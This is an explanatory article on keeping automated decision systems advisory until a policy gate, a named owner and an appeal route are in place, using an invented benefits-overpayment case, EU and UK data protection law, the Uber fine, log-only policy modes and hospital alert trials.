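# Separating advice from enforcement in automated decision systems: suggestion modes, policy gates, named owners and appeals

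## From a flag to an enforced decision

Government agencies, banks, insurers and online platforms use automated systems to flag cases such as possible benefit overpayments, suspected fraudulent payments and claims that fall outside a policy. Some systems pass the flag to a member of staff, who decides what to do. Others act on the person directly by stopping a payment, closing an account or refusing a claim. In a design that separates advice from enforcement, the system advises by default, and a case must pass an explicit check, called a policy gate, before anything happens to the person. A named person or office answers for the rule behind the decision, the organisation records what triggered the rule, and the person affected can appeal.

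An invented case shows where each part sits.

### One file, from screening to appeal

A benefits agency pays housing support to 100,000 people. Every month, its software screens each recipient for overpayment by comparing the earnings they declared with the pay employers reported to the tax office. If the reported pay is more than a fifth higher, the software adds a *flag* to the file. A flag is an output that marks a case as meeting some condition, here suspected overpayment.

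One flagged file belongs to a woman who cleans offices and earns £480 every four weeks. That makes thirteen paydays a year, so one calendar month has two, and for her that month was March. Her employer reported £960, and the software treated the second £480 as undeclared income. But the agency's rules count pay by the weeks in which a person earned it, so she was entitled to all the money she received.

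The software then calculates that she was overpaid by £240, since housing support falls by 50p for each extra pound of earnings. It proposes that the agency take £60 from each of her next four payments. This is a *recommendation*, an output that proposes an outcome that a person may accept or reject. It may appear on the same screen as the flag, but the official has to decide separately whether the suspicion is true and, if it is, whether the proposed remedy is right.

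An official opens the file. He can see the two totals, the proposed deduction and a button to approve it, but the payslips are in another system. When he presses the button, the agency has made a *decision*, the choice of an outcome for a particular person. If he had looked up the payslips, noticed the two paydays and closed the file without a deduction, that would also have been a decision, in this case an *override*, because he would have replaced the system's proposed outcome with a different one.

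So far the woman has lost nothing. On the first of May, the payment software reads the approved deduction and pays her £60 less. That reduced payment is the *enforcement*, the act that puts a decision into effect against someone. The interval between the approval and the payment run may last three weeks or a fraction of a second, depending on how the agency built its systems. Until the payment run, the agency can still correct the mistake without her losing any money.

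She finds out from her bank balance, falls short on the rent and writes to the agency, enclosing her payslips. An *appeal* is the affected person's request for someone with the power to change the outcome to reconsider it. If her letter goes to a call handler who can only read the decision back to her, the agency has received a complaint but has not heard an appeal. Here, the letter reaches a second official, who reads the payslips and restores the £60, but her rent is already late.

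### The same model in two systems

Suppose the agency now removes the first official and lets the payment software read the recommendations directly. The model has the same threshold and error rate and produces the same £240, but the woman now loses her money without anyone having opened her file. The two systems differ only in what the agency allows the output to cause. An inspector who tested only the model could not tell which system it came from. She would have to trace which programs read the output and which of them have permission to alter a payment.

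A single system can also decide some cases and refer others to a person. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) describes the rules of ETIAS, the European Union's travel authorisation scheme for visitors who do not need a visa. The software checks each application against EU and police databases, a watchlist and a set of risk indicators. If nothing matches, it issues the authorisation automatically. If something does, the file goes to a national office, where a person decides. Norway's immigration directorate similarly fully automates only approvals of family residence and citizenship applications. In both schemes the software can grant an application but cannot refuse one. The invented agency has made a comparable division, perhaps without noticing, since its unflagged payments go out without anyone reading the files.

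Advice can affect a person before anyone makes a decision. Between 2015 and 2020, the UK Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officials gave the riskier groups more scrutiny. When the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the law firm Foxglove challenged the tool, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". That may well have been accurate about who signed the refusals. But Palmiotto reports that applicants of certain nationalities were more likely to be refused and waited longer for an answer. This doesn't prove that the tool caused the gap in refusals, since the applicants may have differed in other ways, but the extra scrutiny was part of the tool's design. The Home Office dropped the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear the case.

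For this reason Palmiotto distinguishes triage, which allocates work within an office, from what she calls "automated suspicion", which singles out a person for investigation. The EU Settlement Scheme, through which European residents applied to stay in the UK after Brexit, used triage. Software graded applications by complexity, and the harder ones went to more senior officers. A Home Office tool introduced in 2019 to detect sham marriages is an example of automated suspicion. It sorts couples into green and red, and a red result can lead to interviews, home visits and a delay of up to seventy days before the wedding. Officials make the decisions in both settings, but strangers may inspect a suspected couple's bedroom before anyone has decided anything about their marriage. In the benefits case, the equivalent would be demanding a year of bank statements from everyone flagged, which an agency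 would miss if it counted only deductions as harm.

### Levels of automation

Engineers had to think about this division of labour long before welfare agencies did. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people and computers could share control of remotely operated undersea vehicles, and proposed a scale of ten levels of automation. According to the later textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not.

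The person does everything at the bottom of the scale, and the computer acts without consulting anyone at the top. Two of the middle levels matter most for a benefits agency. In the first, the computer carries out its proposal only if a person approves. In the second, it carries out the proposal unless a person vetoes it within a set time. Both formally put an official in charge, but if that official is ill for a week, no deductions go through under the first arrangement and all of them go through under the second.

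Critics complained that the scale did not help designers choose a level, but according to the textbook, the original paper was never meant to do that. A single scale is also limited because it combines different kinds of work. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated four kinds: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. In the invented agency, collecting the pay records is acquiring information, and producing the flag is analysing it. Proposing to take £60 a month is choosing an action, and the payment run carries it out.

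Separating advice from enforcement concerns whether the choice of action can start the execution without a person or has to wait for one. It does not require anyone to carry out deductions by hand, because a clerk who retyped every approved figure into the payment system would add typing errors without adding any judgement.

Automating the choice changes the official's job even if he still makes the final decision. Parasuraman and colleagues warn that automation alters what people do as well as replacing some of it. An official who is shown a proposed deduction of £240 checks that figure instead of working out his own from the payslips. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, an older laboratory study, suggests that automating the selection of options and automating their execution have different effects. Thirty people carried out a simulated control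 task at various levels of automation. Automated execution helped them most, but only in normal conditions. When the automation failed, people whom it had removed from the execution recovered worse. Automating selection lowered their workload and improved their awareness of the situation, but raised performance only slightly. Because a laboratory control task is very different from work in a benefits office, the result only gives a reason to examine the two functions separately.

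### How common automated decisions are

Few organisations report that they let software decide alone. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, collects the available figures in the draft impact assessment for its *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026). In 2024, 1% of UK businesses that handle digitised personal data used automated decision-making. Among those with 250 or more employees, the share was 10%. The overall 1% represents about 44,000 businesses, but this is a rough estimate because any share from 0.5% to 1.5% rounds to 1%.

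The count is also narrow, because the ICO treats a decision as automated only if no person had a meaningful part in it and it has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. Many organisations describe their systems as "decision support" and so fall outside the count. The invented agency would too, provided its official does more than press the button (the next section covers the legal test). The 1% is therefore a poor guide to how many people have a flag on their file.

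In finance, the share of AI uses that count as automated decision-making depends heavily on the definition. A 2024 Bank of England survey, cited by the ICO, found that 75% of UK financial firms used AI. Of their AI applications, 55% involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. In a separate government survey of organisations that use AI, 84% said that they check the outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. These answers are self-reported, and they do not show what a check consists of or how often it changes anything.

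For the public sector, the ICO relies on a register kept by the Public Law Project, a legal charity. In November 2025 the register listed at least 55 automated tools, ten of which make decisions about legal rights, entitlements or similarly important matters. The government's register listed more than 100 algorithmic tools around the same time, but it also covers tools that only influence a decision or deal with the public, and it rarely gives the number of cases a tool handles. Nobody has a reliable count of the people affected, though the ICO estimates that they are likely to number in the millions.

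### The arguments for and against separation

The first argument for separating advice from enforcement is that it catches errors before they harm anyone. An official could have caught this one by spending ten minutes with the payslips. Without that check, the woman falls behind on her rent, and the agency has to deal with the mistake only if she appeals. The ICO notes that when an automated decision goes wrong, the individual often bears the delay, stress or unfair outcome, rather than the organisation that runs the system. People who depend on a public service also can't switch to another provider, so the agency has little financial reason to look for its own mistakes. A policy gate makes it spend some money on checking before it enforces a decision.

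Separating advice from enforcement also forces the agency to name one person who answers for the rule and another who answers for the deduction. If the payment software acts directly on the model's output, the supplier can say that it only built the model, the analyst that he only chose the threshold of a fifth, and the operations team that it only connected the two. But somebody has to be able to explain to the woman, when she writes in, why her wages looked like fraud.

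But human review adds cost and delay. Agencies automate to save money, and every file that a trained person must read reduces the savings. The Department for Work and Pensions estimates, in figures quoted by the ICO, that its algorithms for detecting fraud in Universal Credit, the main UK working-age benefit, could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31. Delay can also hurt recipients, because those who really are being overpaid build up more debt to repay each month their files wait.

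People are also less consistent than software. Two officials may treat identical files differently because one is stricter, more tired, or was lied to that morning, while the payment software would have treated both the same. The software would also have repeated the two-payday mistake for every cleaner on four-weekly pay, though a uniform mistake is at least easier to find and correct in bulk.

The most awkward objection is that reviewers may approve everything. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described how automation was creating jobs in which operators had a great deal of responsibility and very little to do. An official who has found three hundred flags in a row to be correct has little reason to look up the payslips for the next one. If he never does, the agency is running an enforcing system while also paying a reviewer. The woman may be worse off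 than under full automation, because the agency can tell her that a person considered her case.

Supporters of separation can answer that badly designed gates cause this, and that the official will read the payslips if he has fewer files and the payslips are on his screen. Sceptics can reply that agencies under pressure to save money will build bad gates. Which side is right depends on how often reviewers stop a wrong deduction, how often they block a right one, and how much the reviews cost.

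## When a recommendation counts as a decision in law

An agency whose officials approve every recommendation may still say that its software only gives advice. Whether that is legally correct matters because EU and UK data protection law sets extra conditions for decisions that software makes alone.

The rules on automated decisions do not apply if only a decision can affect a person's rights, the system only recommends, and a member of staff decides. The invented benefits agency could argue this about the cleaner's £60 deduction, since an official pressed the button. SCHUFA, a German credit information company, made much the same argument in the dispute behind *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union. It told a woman who had failed to get a loan that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. Most of the employers studied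 in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* also thought that their recruitment software only supported decisions. SCHUFA's argument failed because of what its customers did with the scores, and many of the employers' arguments failed because of what their own managers did.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, applies to a decision about a person that is "based solely on automated processing" and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The regulation does not define "decision", but its preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

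The CJEU held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, although it is worded as a right, so an organisation can break it even if nobody objects. There are three exceptions. An organisation may let software decide if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to get a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must also give people meaningful information about the logic involved.

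Suppose the benefits agency is in an EU country and lets its payment software act on the recommendations directly. Cutting a woman's housing support affects her significantly, so all three conditions hold. The agency has no contract with her, and her consent would mean little if she had to give it to get her rent paid. The agency would therefore need a law that authorises automated deductions.

If an official takes a real part in the decision, so that the system is only advisory, Article 22's extra conditions no longer apply, but the rest of the GDPR does. The agency still has to process the cleaner's data fairly, keep it accurate and be able to show that it has done so.

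### When a credit score is a decision

SCHUFA estimates whether someone will repay a loan by assigning them to a group of people with similar characteristics and looking at how that group behaved. A lender turned down the woman in the case (OQ in the judgment) after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but called the individual factors and their weights a trade secret. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She then went to court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

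The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The Court read "decision" as covering the result of a creditworthiness calculation. It judged whether the decision was automated by looking at how SCHUFA, the credit agency, produced the score, and did not ask whether a bank employee had considered it afterwards. The Wiesbaden court had found that the score also affected the applicant, since banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low.

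The Court was also worried about a gap in protection, where two companies could divide the work and leave the applicant without an explanation from either. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic to OQ, because it would not have made an automated decision. The bank might have to explain, but it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

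The weak point is the step from a bank's reliance on a score to the claim that the score is itself a decision. A commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) accepts that SCHUFA produces its scores automatically and that refusing credit falls under Article 22, but finds it less clear that a score can be a decision. It notes that the CJEU settled this by relying on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave. A score alone does not deny anyone credit, and a bank is free to ignore it. The best reply is that this freedom does not help applicants if banks hardly ever use it. But the score's legal status then depends on how banks behave, which the scoring company does not control. If banks began lending to half of the people with low scores, the same score would be harder to call a decision.

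Boardman concludes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency, as well as the lender, must comply with Article 22. This is a problem for a firm that sells only advice, because describing the score as guidance in the sales contract would not remove the duty if customers treated the score as a decision.

A company might sell the same tenant score to two letting agents. The first rejects everyone below 500, while the second reads references and often accepts people with low scores. On the Court's reasoning, the company is probably making a decision each time it calculates a score for one of the first agent's applicants, and it needs one of the three exceptions. It probably isn't making one when it scores the second agent's applicants. If the company doesn't know how its customers use the score, it can't tell which rules it has to follow.

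The Court did not say what share of refusals would amount to drawing "strongly" on a score. Its argument about the gap in protection also concerned a case in which one company scored the applicant and another refused her. An agency that runs its own software has the logic and makes the final decision, so it cannot claim that someone else has the explanation. A dispute with such an agency is more likely to be about whether its official took a real part in the decision.

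### The fine on Uber

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022. A French human rights organisation took the complaints to the French regulator, the CNIL, but the Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

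Uber deactivated drivers' accounts temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. They affected drivers significantly because drivers with blocked accounts could not take rides or earn money through Uber. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions.

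Uber disputes part of this account, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The company said that suspensions for suspected fraud, such as taking needless detours to raise the fare, were usually brief, and that it did not make them permanent without human review. It also denied ever automating permanent deactivations for low ratings. It called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and said it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only deactivations for low ratings in one year, so it does not show how many drivers lost income during temporary suspensions.

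The fine is the second largest under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023. PPC Land, a trade publication, puts it at about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025. The legal maximum is 4%. Uber has stopped the violations, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, and has appealed. No court has given a final ruling.

If the Dutch authority's decision is upheld on appeal, it will support the view that a temporary suspension can be a decision under Article 22. It is less useful to an organisation whose staff look at the files, because the authority found no human involvement and so did not have to say how much would be enough.

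### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The European Commission proposed a new version of Article 22 in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, but the EU has not amended the article. PPC Land reports that the proposal would replace the individual right with conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also make clear that an organisation may let software decide even where a person could have.

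The governments of the member states agreed their negotiating position on the package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament can begin only after the Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm summary published on 10 November, describes the governments' changes on pseudonymised data, excessive requests and the reporting of data breaches. It does not mention Article 22, so it does not show whether the governments have accepted or dropped the Commission's version of that article. For now, organisations in the EU have to follow the existing article as the CJEU interpreted it in the SCHUFA case.

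### The UK's new rules

The UK has already made its rules more permissive. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. The ICO describes the reform as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted by Inside Privacy).

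A UK organisation can now generally let software make significant decisions if it has a lawful basis for using the data and provides four safeguards. It must tell people about the decision, let them make representations, let them obtain human intervention and let them contest the outcome. Tighter rules still apply to sensitive data. An organisation also cannot rely on "recognised legitimate interests", the UK's list of pre-approved public-interest purposes, to justify an automated decision.

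If a system is found to be making decisions rather than only advising, an EU organisation with no exception to rely on must therefore stop using it that way, while a UK organisation can usually continue if it adds the safeguards. The ICO has given employers the choice of applying the safeguards or making sure that a person gives meaningful consideration to every candidate.

Article 22A also puts the test of human involvement into the legislation. A decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This *meaningful human involvement* is what separates a person who took a real part in a decision from one who only approved it. The ICO explains how it would apply the test in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. The reviewer should:

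- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- have the ability, discretion and authority to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take account of the data and other factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should consider every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because nobody considers the cases they miss. Designing the system does not count as meaningful involvement either, since the designers finish their work before any particular person's case arises. The ICO also wants organisations to record how the reviewer was involved. In one of its examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is repeatedly late. If an HR manager reviews the attendance data and then decides to issue a warning, the manager's involvement is meaningful.

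Under the draft, some automatic outcomes are not decisions by the system. If a shop decides in advance which payment cards it will accept, its till only applies a rule that a person has set. The ICO would probably say that the benefits agency's software does make a decision, because it compares two records of a woman's earnings and concludes that she was overpaid. That looks much more like evaluating her personal data than checking the type of a card. The agency might argue that its software also only applies rules, because managers chose the threshold of a fifth and the rule of 50p in the pound, and the draft does not say exactly where a simple rule ends.

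Favourable decisions can count too. The ICO lists both approving and refusing access to a public service among decisions with a legal effect. A benefits system that automatically grants claims and sends all doubtful ones to officials may therefore still need safeguards for the grants. The parallel rules for law enforcement in the *Data Protection Act 2018*, which the reform also changed, are narrower because they treat a decision as significant only if its effect on the person is adverse.

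The guidance is not confirmed as final. The ICO's consultation on it closed on 29 May 2026, and the law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) expected a final text that summer. The ICO's introduction to the guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), still presents it as a consultation draft. Articles 22A to 22D are binding regardless, but the ICO could still change its list of criteria or its examples.

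### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, a system that only advises can still face strict requirements. Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk systems, and an annex lists the uses that may count as high-risk. According to the National Law Review, these can include AI used in recruitment, performance evaluation, task allocation and disciplinary decisions, even where a person formally makes the final decision.

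The person responsible for oversight must be able to understand the system's output, assess it critically, and disregard, override or reverse it where appropriate. According to the National Law Review, oversight has to be substantive, not merely procedural. The requirements for the listed uses apply from 2 December 2027.

A system can fall under the AI Act without breaching Article 22 of the GDPR. Suppose a recruiter uses an AI tool to rank applicants but reads every application carefully before rejecting anyone. Article 22 does not apply because she has taken a real part in each decision, but the tool may still be high-risk under the AI Act. A system can also breach Article 22 without falling under the AI Act. The National Law Review notes that the decision against Uber does not determine whether its software is an AI system under the Act.

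### Hard cases

Suppose the official at the benefits agency has three minutes for each file, but the payslips are in another system and he would need about ten minutes to find the two paydays. He has the authority to reject the deduction, but not the time to look at the evidence that would give him a reason to. On the criteria in the ICO's draft, his involvement is probably not meaningful, because he cannot take account of the relevant data. The draft sets no minimum time, and three minutes could be enough if the payslips were on his screen and the question were simple.

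A high approval rate would not prove this by itself, because a careful official would agree with nearly all the recommendations of software that was right 98 times out of 100. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarises older ICO advice that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. The agency would be in a stronger position if its records showed which documents the official had opened and why he had agreed. A later section covers how often reviewers depart from a system's advice.

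The agency could try to save time by having the software rank files so that officials read only some of them. A recruitment case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* shows the problem with this. A tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager has been trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicks the button. The same manager may still be meaningfully involved in decisions to hire green candidates. The organisation therefore has to assess what happens to each group of files rather than classify the whole system as advisory.

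The effect of leaving a file unread depends on what happens if nobody opens it. If the agency ranks 5,000 suspected overpayments and its officials read the top 500, the other 4,500 people may keep their full payments. The ranking has spared them an investigation, which would be hard to call a significant harm. But if the agency ranks new applications for housing support in the same way, an applicant near the bottom may wait for months without any money, although the agency has never formally refused her. She could reasonably argue that the ranking has affected her as much as a refusal would. The ICO's case study does not settle her claim, because the red candidates were actually rejected.

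A suspension pending review is harder to defend as advice, because the system acts first and a person looks at the case later. The ICO says that human involvement must come before the organisation applies the decision to the person. Its draft says that an automated freeze on a bank account because of possible fraud can be a significant decision. An employee who reviews the freeze on Monday may lift it, but the customer has already spent the weekend without access to his money. In the Uber case, the Dutch authority similarly treated temporary deactivations as decisions, although Uber said most were short.

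The bank has a good practical reason to suspend first, because a thief might empty the account if it waited until Monday. UK law allows the bank to freeze the account automatically as long as it provides the safeguards. In the EU, the bank would need to show that a law authorises the freeze or that its contract with the customer makes it necessary. The GDPR's preamble mentions monitoring and preventing fraud as a purpose for which a law might authorise automated decisions. A very short hold might also fall short of a significant effect, though a few hours could matter a great deal to someone trying to pay for a hotel room that night.

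Under the law enforcement rules in the UK's *Data Protection Act 2018*, an authority may omit the usual safeguards for automated decisions for certain reasons, such as avoiding harm to a criminal investigation. It must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This review is a separate step, so the original decision still counts as automated even if the reviewer reads the whole file.

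## Suggestion modes, from silent logging to a hard stop

The benefits agency still has to choose what its software does after detecting a possible overpayment. At one extreme, the software records it in a log that no official reads. At the other, it stops the full payment from going out. The choice affects how hard it is for an official to disagree and how much the agency learns about its own errors.

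A *suggestion mode* is any setting in which a system's output has no effect until a person acts on it. In order of force, the usual settings would treat the cleaner's file like this:

| Setting | What the official sees | What it costs him to ignore it | What the agency learns about errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Nothing, because the software only logs its output | Nothing | Where he and the software disagree when neither has influenced the other |
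| Flag | A mark for suspected overpayment | Nothing | Which flagged files turn out to be fine, but little about the rest if he stops opening them |
| Recommendation | A proposed deduction of £240 | The time to work out his own answer | How often he changes the proposal |
| Pre-selected default | The deduction already filled in | He has to notice it and clear it | Less, since an unchanged default can mean agreement or inattention |
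| Soft stop | A warning that halts the full payment until he dismisses it or gives a reason | A click or a sentence | His reasons, if he gives real ones |
| Hard stop | A block on the full payment that he cannot dismiss | He can't ignore it, and has to ask someone else to lift it | Mostly the errors that people complain about |

A hard stop is enforcement rather than a suggestion, because the woman loses money unless someone intervenes. A default is also enforcement if the deduction goes through whenever nobody has opened the file by the payment run. This default matches the veto arrangement on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

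Shadow mode gives the clearest comparison between the software's decisions and the official's. Suppose the official reads the payslips and approves the full payment, while the log shows a proposed deduction of £240. The agency has found a probable error in its software without the cleaner losing any money. It can also find overpayments that the official caught and the software missed. But someone still has to establish who was right in each disagreement, and the software saves no work while it stays in shadow mode.

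Defaults are harder to learn from. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert that recommended blood pressure drugs for patients with kidney disease. Doctors later cancelled eight of the orders as errors, and in four of those cases the patient had reported the mistake. One patient had found losartan on a visit summary and wrote that they had never taken it. Still, doctors signed only about a third of the orders placed from the pre-checked default. Signing was a separate step, so they had another chance to change their minds.

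A stop can protect the cleaner or hurt her, depending on which action it halts, though an official may see much the same box on his screen either way. If the software holds back her housing support until he explains the second £480, she goes without money while she waits. If it instead holds back the deduction until he has opened her payslips, she keeps her money in the meantime.

The terms also vary between studies. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses "hard stop" for an alert that a prescriber must answer before moving on, which is a soft stop in the table above. Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, use the term only for alerts that prevent an action or need a third party to override them. The difference matters because a doctor working at night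 can answer a question on the screen but may not be able to reach a third party.

### How software separates logging from blocking

Website owners can test a rule before enforcing it by sending browsers a Content Security Policy, which lists the places from which a site's pages may load scripts and other material. In enforcing mode, the browser blocks anything from elsewhere. In report-only mode, it loads the page as usual and reports what it would have blocked. If a shop has forgotten to list the source of an outside script that its checkout page needs, it can learn this from a report before the policy stops customers from paying.

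The email standard DMARC lets the owner of a domain tell other mail servers what to do with messages that claim to come from the domain but fail authentication checks. With *none*, the owner requests no special treatment but can still receive reports. With *quarantine*, the middle setting, the owner asks servers to treat the message as suspicious, which usually means putting it in the spam folder. With *reject*, the owner asks them to refuse it. A company that goes straight to *reject* may lose its own newsletters if it has forgotten about the outside firm that sends them. Even *reject* is formally a request, since the receiving server makes the final choice.

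Wikipedia's edit filter checks an edit when someone tries to save it. Depending on its settings, a filter can log the match silently, *tag* the edit so that other editors notice it, *warn* the person making it, or *disallow* it. Someone who gets a warning can usually save the edit by submitting it again. This is a soft stop, but the person under suspicion decides whether to override it, whereas in the benefits office the official would. Both well-meaning newcomers and vandals therefore get a chance to fix the problem or carry on.

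Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers logging and enforcing modes for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by calling other software. A shop might use an agent that can issue refunds through its payment system. A gateway intercepts each call and checks it against the shop's policies before allowing it, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The shop can make each policy active or log-only, according to AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*. The gateway evaluates a log-only policy on real requests, but the result never affects what the agent may do. The shop can also put the whole set of policies into log-only mode, and then even the active ones block nothing.

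AWS counts the requests whose outcome a logged policy would have changed. Suppose the shop is testing a ban on refunds above £500. If the count stays at zero for several weeks, activating the ban would not block any current requests, but a badly written rule that never matches anything would also produce a zero. If the count is forty, the shop has to read those requests to find out whether they came from fraudsters or from legitimate customers returning expensive items. If a customer has no labelled examples for a policy that relies on a confidence score, AWS recommends classifying samples from the high, middle and low score ranges.

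Separate tests can also miss how two rules interact. AWS evaluates each logged policy with the active ones but not with other logged policies. Suppose no active policy permits refunds, and the shop is testing one policy that would permit them and another that would forbid large ones. The ban shows a count of zero because every refund already fails. Once the shop activates both policies, the ban starts blocking large refunds.

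The product enforces a new policy unless the customer chooses log-only.

### What a flag can do by itself

Anyone can ignore a flag, but it may still change decisions a great deal. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) studies RCFilters, a tool that puts coloured marks beside recent Wikipedia edits that a machine-learning model rates as possibly damaging. Editors choose whether to switch the tool on, and they can leave a marked edit alone or revert it, which restores the earlier version of the page.

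The study covered 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020. The model gives every edit a score from 0 to 1, and a mark appears only if the score passes a threshold. An edit just above the threshold should be about as bad as one just below it, so a jump in reverts at that point is probably an effect of the mark. The researchers therefore used a method called regression discontinuity, comparing edits whose scores were within 0.03 of a threshold.

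They estimate that editors on English Wikipedia reverted about 6% of edits just below the "maybe damaging" threshold and 17% of those just above it. At "likely damaging", the share rose from about 25% to 47%, and at "very likely damaging" from about 73% to 80%. The estimate for the highest threshold is less reliable because bots on some language editions revert edits that pass it.

So two edits of nearly the same quality can be treated very differently because one scored slightly higher. TeBlunthuis and colleagues question whether a threshold is a fair way to direct attention. They prefer the approach of Huggle, another Wikipedia tool, which sorts edits by how likely they are to be damaging. The benefits agency's 20% threshold has the same problem. A recipient whose reported pay is 21% above what she declared gets a flag, and one at 19% does not, although their cases may be almost identical.

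Wikipedia's volunteers tend to be suspicious of people who edit without an account, but marking edits as "likely damaging" narrowed the gap between how often they reverted unregistered and registered users. Just below the threshold for that mark, they reverted 33.5% of edits by unregistered people and 15.5% of edits by registered users. Just above it, they reverted 50.2% and 44.5%. The mark drew attention to bad edits by registered users that would otherwise have passed. At the highest threshold, however, the mark increased the odds of a revert more for unregistered people.

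A second comparison, between registered users with and without a profile page, had the opposite result. Not having a page is a sign that a user may be new. At the "maybe damaging" threshold, the mark raised reverts from 5.6% to 18.1% for users without a profile page, but only from 4% to 7.4% for users with one. The researchers suggest that users without profile pages may not have faced excessive scrutiny in the first place, or that the model's own bias against them may explain the result, but they could not tell which.

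The researchers also counted how often a third editor undid a revert, because equal revert rates don't show that the reverts were right. An undone revert suggests that the original edit had been acceptable. For unregistered people at the "likely damaging" threshold, the share of reverts undone this way fell from 3.08% to 2.81%. But the total number of reverts rose much more, so on these averages contested reverts rose from about 10 to 14 per 1,000 edits. The mark made each revert slightly more reliable but exposed more people to a questionable one. The measure also misses bad reverts that nobody noticed.

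### Stronger alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have more experience with stronger settings, because prescribing software often interrupts doctors with warnings. In *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, clinicians responded much more to alerts that interrupted them than to those that didn't. Postponing an interruptive alert saved them no time over completing it, partly because the alert came back.

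Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a much stronger alert in a randomised trial, published in 2010. They wanted to stop doctors prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because taking both makes bleeding much more likely. Penn Medicine, the university's medical centre, describes the alert as a "nearly hard stop". It blocked the order unless the clinician certified that the patient needed both drugs, and the researchers deliberately made certifying this inconvenient. The alert was still a soft stop, though a very demanding one, because clinicians could override it without anyone else's approval.

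The researchers assigned 1,981 clinicians to this alert or to the hospitals' existing arrangement, in which a pharmacist intervened. A response counted as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the group with the new stop and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the other group. At the second group's rate, about 26 of the first group's alerts would have succeeded, so the stop seems to have changed the outcome of about 85.

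The university's ethics board ended the trial after six months because four patients had waited for drugs they needed immediately, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. Penn Medicine says none of them came to harm, though the researchers considered the delays clinically important. The board had at first rejected the trial because the hard stop seemed so certain to work that leaving a control group without it would be unethical.

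The trial's main measure was whether doctors reordered the drug within ten minutes, which did not distinguish a prevented mistake from a delayed treatment. A doctor who gave up on a necessary antibiotic would not have reordered it either. The comparison of 85 changed outcomes with four delays is also incomplete, because nobody knows how many of the 85 patients would otherwise have bled. The trial does show that the researchers had to look at patients' outcomes as well as doctors' clicks. When Penn Medicine described the results, about 300 patients a year at the two hospitals still received both drugs, and some, such as certain HIV patients, had good reason to.

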